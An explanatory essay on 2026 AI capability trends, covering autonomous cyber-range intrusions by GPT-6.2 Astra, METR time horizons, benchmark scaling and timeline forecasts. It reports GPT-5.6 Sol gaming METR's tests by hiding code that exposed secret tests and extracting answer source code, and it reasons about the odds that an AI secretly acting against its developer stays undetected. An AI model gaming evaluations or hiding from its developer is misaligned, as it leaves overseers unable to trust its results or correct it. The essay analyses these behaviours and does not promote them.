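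A model can report a software flaw that doesn't exist, much as it can invent a degree in a biography. But it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, and if the exploit works, the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why users such as the internet company Cloudflare saw few false alarms from Mythos. The model was skilled enough at exploiting flaws to check its guesses this way, but it has no similar test when someone asks where a minor philosopher studied.

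By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The Last Ones had a planned route to victory, but the builders of Zero Energy deliberately left no way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

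OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools.

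These runs directly test the compounding argument. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If every wrong token had made the run fail, as the formula assumes, even a 50% chance of success would have required fewer than one error in 100 million tokens. Much of that total may be text the model read rather than wrote, but even if it wrote only a hundredth of the tokens, the limit would still be about one error in a million. No language model is that accurate, yet this one succeeded 12 times out of 12, so it must have made many mistakes and recovered from them.

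The experiments also show that the lack of a good world model is less of an obstacle on this kind of task than it seems. A model with a poor internal picture of a network can get the missing information from the network itself by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Marcus could still be right about what is inside the model.

Developers also did not wait for models to stop hallucinating. Both Astra models are general-purpose language models. If the tools and checkers around them count as the missing invention, that invention already exists, so the need for it is no reason to expect ten more years of safety.

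### Real networks have defenders

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. It had automated protection software, but no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. AISI had switched off one of the protections built into Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on.

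AISI also gives reasons why its test may understate what the model can do. Larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could all improve the results. A real network may also be easier to enter because it can contain old and forgotten systems, which Zero Energy lacked.

The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a defender can make an attacker's mistakes permanent. If a method works one time in ten, and each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attack down for good, the attacker succeeds only about 53% of the time, even with unlimited tries. An attack with five such stages succeeds about 4% of the time, because the risk of failure again compounds, as in LeCun's argument.

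An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they breach can get round this by attacking many. If each attack has a 4% chance of success, attacking 100 similar targets gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, 100 attacks would cost about $17,000. The number of victims can therefore rise even when good defences protect a particular organisation.

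Evidence from real attacks is more modest than the test results. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that officials and executives considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported later that month that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

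Two months later the NCSC did report a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the attackers' AI tools are cheap and fast, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures, much like the method with many tries. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. So AI is already causing harm, but criminals are not yet known to be doing what the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

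One reason may be that AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such safeguards protect much less once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, has the same abilities. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match December's results around the middle of 2027.

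Whether AI can now break into defended networks unaided depends partly on what counts as defended. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Astra's record against real systems is still mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges based on such systems (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

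### Plans without feedback

A model that can take over a simulated network may still be bad at most other things, including other dangerous things. Unreliability still limits a model when a plan is long and the model can't check along the way whether the plan is working. Early mistakes then lead to later ones, as they did in the FActScore biographies.

Staying hidden is a good example. An AI system that tried to act against its developer for months without being noticed would get little feedback on how well it was hiding, because a suspicious developer might say nothing and keep watching. Its first clear sign of a mistake could be getting shut down. A system with a 1% chance of giving itself away each day would have about a 40% chance of lasting three months, and it could not try again if it were caught.

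Physical work is slower to check than software. Twenty tries at a piece of code may take minutes, but twenty week-long laboratory experiments run one after another take almost five months, and each uses up materials. Feedback on persuasion and politics is slow and also hard to interpret, because many things besides one campaign affect an election.

These limits apply most to a system acting alone. A person misusing a model can supply some of the judgement it lacks by discarding bad suggestions and asking again, so the model only has to be right often enough to be worth consulting. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so its results provide little evidence about this kind of misuse.

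Chatbots' errors are therefore better evidence against some dangers than others. They give some reason to doubt that a current model could carry out a secret plan over many months, but almost no reason to doubt that it could break into a poorly defended network. They also can't show how soon a model could carry out such a plan, because that depends on how quickly developers make models more reliable on work that no program can check.

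## How fast have capabilities grown, and were the recent jumps off trend?

To judge how soon models will manage harder work, a forecaster needs a way to measure progress. Percentage scores work poorly because a score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, and a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures models in human working time instead. Its chart measures something narrower than AI's ability to replace office workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it endlessly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of them.

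### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people typically need.

METR therefore starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks* explains that they earn extra for speed or success, and fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts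 as four hours long.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some agent is *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1. The curve then gives it a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours.

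When agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every eight-hour task, because results vary among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would have helped mainly with the mixed third.

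### Doubling times

The chart begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or one every seven months or so.

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. The doubling times below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the growth per year follows from them.

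| Models included | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | not given | 17 times |

The interval in the first row comes from the original tasks, because METR did not rerun the oldest models. The first two intervals narrowly miss overlapping, which is decent evidence that growth sped up. The exact speed is less certain. The doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days on the old tasks, so changing the tasks was enough to make progress look about a fifth faster. The 89-day figure is based on even fewer models.

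The next table shows individual models. The first five rows are approximate because they come from METR's January revision, and METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
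| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take it literally, because METR has few tasks of that length and the interval is very wide. The Mythos figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which notes that METR called it the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

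By June, cheating had added to the measurement problems caused by a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes or failures.

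In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double about every 3.6 months.

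Models reached a 40-hour working week by November 2026, which a rough calculation puts well ahead of the long-run trend but within the range of the faster trends METR had already measured in January. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours takes almost three doublings. Counting from November 2025, the 196-day trend reaches 40 hours in June 2027, the 131-day trend in December 2026 and the 89-day trend in August 2026. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the match could be closer or looser than it looks.

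### How far to trust the chart

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January revision take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of them, and the other 26 durations are estimates. Only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements beyond that length are unreliable.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and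 counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend itself could be wrong if the error grows with the length of the task, for example because METR's longest tasks happened to go to its ablest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), drops this assumption and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in the models.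 This can't be the whole explanation, because horizons doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were both beyond the easier range.

Some recent jumps also look smaller at a higher standard of reliability. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the chart of 80% horizons, although its 50% horizon drew a lot of attention. Another commenter reported that some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the 50% figures. A developer who can't easily check an agent's work would care more about the 80% horizon. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts that horizon at only three hours in April 2026, when the 50% horizon was 16 hours or more.

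A more basic limit is that nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of colleagues' past decisions, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

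AI-written code can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a study in which METR asked software project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed such tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If that rate held for METR's own tasks, an agent would produce acceptable work only about a quarter of the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

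### Two measures that don't use human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2022, because the older ones are now too easy and early models would all have scored near zero on the newest. The ECI links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. If models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so all three models can be placed on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

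According to *METR Time Horizons*, the top ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, much as METR's horizons did. Both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, but METR's figures for how long tasks take humans can't have caused the change in the ECI. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that developers had found a new source of improvement in reinforcement learning, which at first took little computing power, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 once this training uses a large share of their computing power. If The Information's figure of 3.6 months is right, growth in METR's horizons had not slowed by November.

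Progress may have accelerated a second time. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

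The shape of the change is also open to dispute. One reader replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that it fits a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The steeper slope, if it lasts, would matter more for the future than the jump.

In late 2026, OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, broke from the earlier trend. The ECI and METR's index did not, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more output. A new model could be much better at predicting the next word but gain less from long reasoning, so its benchmark scores would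 rise only at the usual rate.

The second measure is closer to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

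This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a program can grade. But a client would still have reason to prefer the human's version in more than half of the projects. Freelance projects also differ from many jobs in that they come with a written brief and end when the client has the files.

### Mathematics in 2026

The most startling gains of the year came in mathematics. FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark of original problems with answers that a program can check. Many of them would take a specialist hours or days. Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems.

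In September OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between high benchmark scores and new mathematics, which was reasonable because every benchmark problem has an answer that someone already knows.

Three results from 2026 give an idea of the range:

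- **The unit-distance conjecture**, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).
- **The Navier–Stokes problem** concerns the equations that engineers and weather forecasters use for flowing liquids and gases. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down, for example by giving an infinite speed at some point. This is the Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's September solution addresses.
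- **The Riemann hypothesis**, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and another of the Millennium Prize problems. In November, a proof found with AI settled it.

In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open math problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Beating that date by decades doesn't show that AI's ability jumped, because the researchers may have misjudged a steady trend.

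### Why steady progress can look sudden

A model's test score can jump even when its ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose the model takes the same test every month. Its score will follow an S-shaped curve. At first the score hardly moves because nearly all the questions are far too hard. It shoots up when the model reaches the difficulty of most of the questions, then slows near the top because few questions are left.

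Statisticians often straighten such curves with log-odds. If a model's score is *p*, written as a fraction, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 10% has −2.2, and a score of 90% has 2.2. On this scale, some changes that look alike turn out to be very different:

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
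| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 94% | 54 | 3.16 |

Going from 2% to 4% is almost as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. Todd says he failed to appreciate this when he made his early forecasts. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will guess far too low.

FrontierMath is a good test case. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Going from 2% to 40% in the next 13 months was a gain of about 3.5 in log-odds, or 0.27 a month. At the same pace, the score nine months later would have been about 88%, and the actual score was 94%. The 2026 rise looks like a leap in percentage points, but extending the earlier log-odds trend in a straight line would have come close to predicting it. Two dates are too few to prove that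 the trend was straight, though, and the forecast would have been a bold one.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. That is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, almost the same pace as FrontierMath's in its first 13 months. If that pace continued, the score would be above 90% within a year. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the remaining projects may be hard in ways that the first 41% were not.

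Researchers had a version of this argument years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, with little gradual improvement in between. For instance, GPT-3's smaller versions got almost no arithmetic problems right, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear like this, nobody can foresee them by studying smaller models, and a dangerous one could arrive without warning.

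Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. Arithmetic tests gave credit only if every digit was right. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with its size. At 70% per digit, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right about 3% of the time, compared with 35% at 90% per digit and 82% at 98%. When Schaeffer and his coauthors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sharp rises became gradual.

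Their reply explains many of the old examples, but it is only partly reassuring. Partial credit may show a trend better, but many tasks have no effect unless they are completed. One false step invalidates a proof, for example, and a break-in that stops partway fails. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only four points apart on the ECI, but Sol never took over the simulated company network in AISI's hardest test, while Astra did so in every run it completed. A model can therefore become dangerous in a particular way after only a modest gain on a general scale.

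Whether a change in AI capability counts as a big leap also depends on the measure chosen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat, and that no measure of AI has this property. Nobody knows whether going from 162 to 166 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 142 to 146, or whether ten extra hours of horizon means the same at every length. Log-odds straighten some curves, but they aren't a true scale of ability either.

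Despite Lewis's objection, we can still ask whether a measure has departed from its own past trend, which is what forecasters who extend trends need to know. Two measures with different designs provide good evidence of faster growth since 2024. The evidence for another change since late 2025 is weaker and comes mainly from one company. So far, big changes in training have shown up more as faster growth than as sudden jumps. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, he found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

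### Why checkable work came first

Capabilities have grown fastest in mathematics, programming and hacking, where results can be verified, which makes these tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. Research plans are harder to use for training because nobody can grade a million of them, and some would take years to succeed or fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

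So the fast trends might describe only the part of human work that suits this kind of training. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are small tests, but the first resembles the daily work of METR's researchers.

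Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model. A record ECI score is therefore not enough for a model to meet that standard, but a single pass mark can't show how close the models came or how fast they are improving.

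In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well models do tasks set by the companies' own staff. He put the models' horizons on these tasks at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also estimated the same models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their ECI scores, and those were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

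Part of that gap may come from the comparison. Naam estimated the METR figure from another index, the ECI, which his critics say may not be the right one. They add that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate. Employees may also give harder problems to better models, which would lower the measured horizon. But only very large errors of this kind could turn 12 minutes into several hours, and the direction of the gap agrees with what METR found about messy tasks and rejected code.

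However, scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have risen about as fast as scores in mathematics. METR also found similar exponential trends when it estimated time horizons in other fields, although the horizons differed widely in length. Some skill therefore seems to carry over from work that a program can mark to work that it can't.

Forecast dates depend most on whether the horizon for messy work grows as fast as METR's. If it does, even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which at 131 days each would put messy work less than two years behind. Naam thinks it grows more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart would suggest. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening, and a forecaster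 who applies METR's doubling time to all work will give dates that are too early.

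## How do forecasters turn trends into dates?

A trend gives a date only when a forecaster also decides how far it has to go. Suppose a quantity now stands at *a*, has to reach *b*, and doubles every *D* months. Then

wait in months = *D* × log₂(*b*/*a*)

Forecasters have applied this formula to computing power, time horizons and the speed of software engineers. Researchers can measure the current level and the doubling time, at least roughly, but the level AI has to reach is largely a guess.

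### Comparisons with the brain

The earliest forecasts of this kind projected when computing power would reach the level of the human brain. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, begins its short history of them with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2028. Kurzweil and Legg have kept those dates for about 25 years.

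Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system, not just to run one. It also accounted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, a developer's computers are in effect twice as powerful. Forecasters call this combined measure of computation and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Cotra projected when effective compute would reach the amount needed for training. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

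The weakest assumption is that a computer needs about as much computation as a brain to learn the same things. It might need a thousand times more or a thousand times less. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that effective compute currently grows about 13-fold a year, 5-fold from better algorithms and 2.6-fold from more computing power. At that rate, each thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by 2.7 years, and by more if growth is slower.

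Forecasters also misjudged the pace of growth. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which kept the brain comparison and added AI's help with AI research, gave 2040 when he built it. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with the newer figures the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's "direct approach" of 2023 used the measured relationship between training computation and a model's skill at predicting text, rather than a comparison with the brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing was indistinguishable from a person's over a long document. But nobody knew how long a document the model would have to write this well before it could also do the author's job.

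By 2025, models were doing tasks that researchers could time, and the AI Futures Project considered these times better evidence about the requirement than any comparison with the brain.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, became the most popular replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. If AI could fully automate a job once its horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow 167-fold, or 7.4 doublings. That would take 2.6 years at METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, and 4.0 years at the 196-day doubling time for models since 2019.

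Uncertainty about the starting point affects the date less than the wide interval for Opus 4.6 suggests. On the faster trend, horizons would reach a working year in 3.1 years if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, and in 1.8 years if it was 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found that all horizons might be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by only about five months.

The choice of target matters much more:

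| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Date at 131 days | Date at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | One working month | 3.8 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | One working year | 7.4 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 100 working years | 14.0 | early 2031 | mid-2033 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | One working year | 9.4 | mid-2029 | spring 2031 |

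Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the target should be 100 working years. The target is hard to set because much of a year in a job consists of short tasks, which a model with a one-week horizon might handle one by one. The rest depends on knowledge of colleagues, customers and past decisions, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out. A model with a short horizon could therefore automate most of a job, while one with a very long horizon could still fail at it. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

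A model also has different horizons for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon at about 20 times METR's figure for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, where its author had expected 4 times. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it puts the horizon at a half or a third of METR's figure. If this shortfall stays the same size, it adds four to seven months to a forecast at 131 days per doubling. The 33-fold gap that Naam found would add almost two years.

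The forecast date also depends on the shape of the curve. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, but an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Anyone who expects such an AI must therefore expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, with each doubling quicker than the last. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. It is also intuitively plausible, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

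Even a slight bend in the trend can shift the forecast by years. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in 1.9 years instead of 2.6, and becomes infinite after 3.6. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, reaching a working year takes 3.7 years. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Kwa found that changing only the input that controls this bend can move the date from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine that input precisely.

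The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of such a bend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely explanation, because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth.

A straight extrapolation also assumes that the trend's causes will continue. Shortages of investment, chips or electricity could slow the trend, and AI's own help with research could speed it up. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's chart starts in 2019, so the rule would carry its trend to about 2033. The last column of the table extends the trend further than the rule supports.

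### Extending the speed-up of programmers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched its preferred measure to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 2x means they finish the same work in half the time. The project forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

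The project's simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one does more than remove the starting value. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the coding almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The work then takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so

uplift = 1/(1 − *f*) and uplift − 1 = *f*/(1 − *f*)

An uplift of 2x means that AI does half of the work, and 20x means that it does 95%. Uplift minus one equals the odds of *f*, the automated share. If these odds grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line, as it does for a typical benchmark score, so the automated share follows the same S-shaped curve as the score.

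The model needs only three inputs, and the project published Kokotajlo's median for each:

- **Uplift now: 2x.** He treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the minimum. An Anthropic staff survey from April had averaged 4x.
- **Doubling time of uplift minus one: 5 months.** Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings. The project stretched the seven months to about a year, because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. That gave 3.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo chose a longer time out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.
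- **Uplift at which an Automated Coder exists: 20x.** The project's full model gives 32x, but Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

If uplift in August was only 1.2x, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, which moves the date to May 2029. The next table changes one input at a time.

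| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 14 months | 4.2 | 59 | July 2031 |
| Required uplift 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The date depends most on the doubling time. Making it twice as long adds 21 months, while raising the required uplift from 20x to 40x adds only five. The 14-month figure comes from the slow end of Kwa's inputs, which imply that uplift minus one would double every 5 to 14 months without any extra help from AI. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, although Kwa's model covers all AI research, which may be harder to automate than coding.

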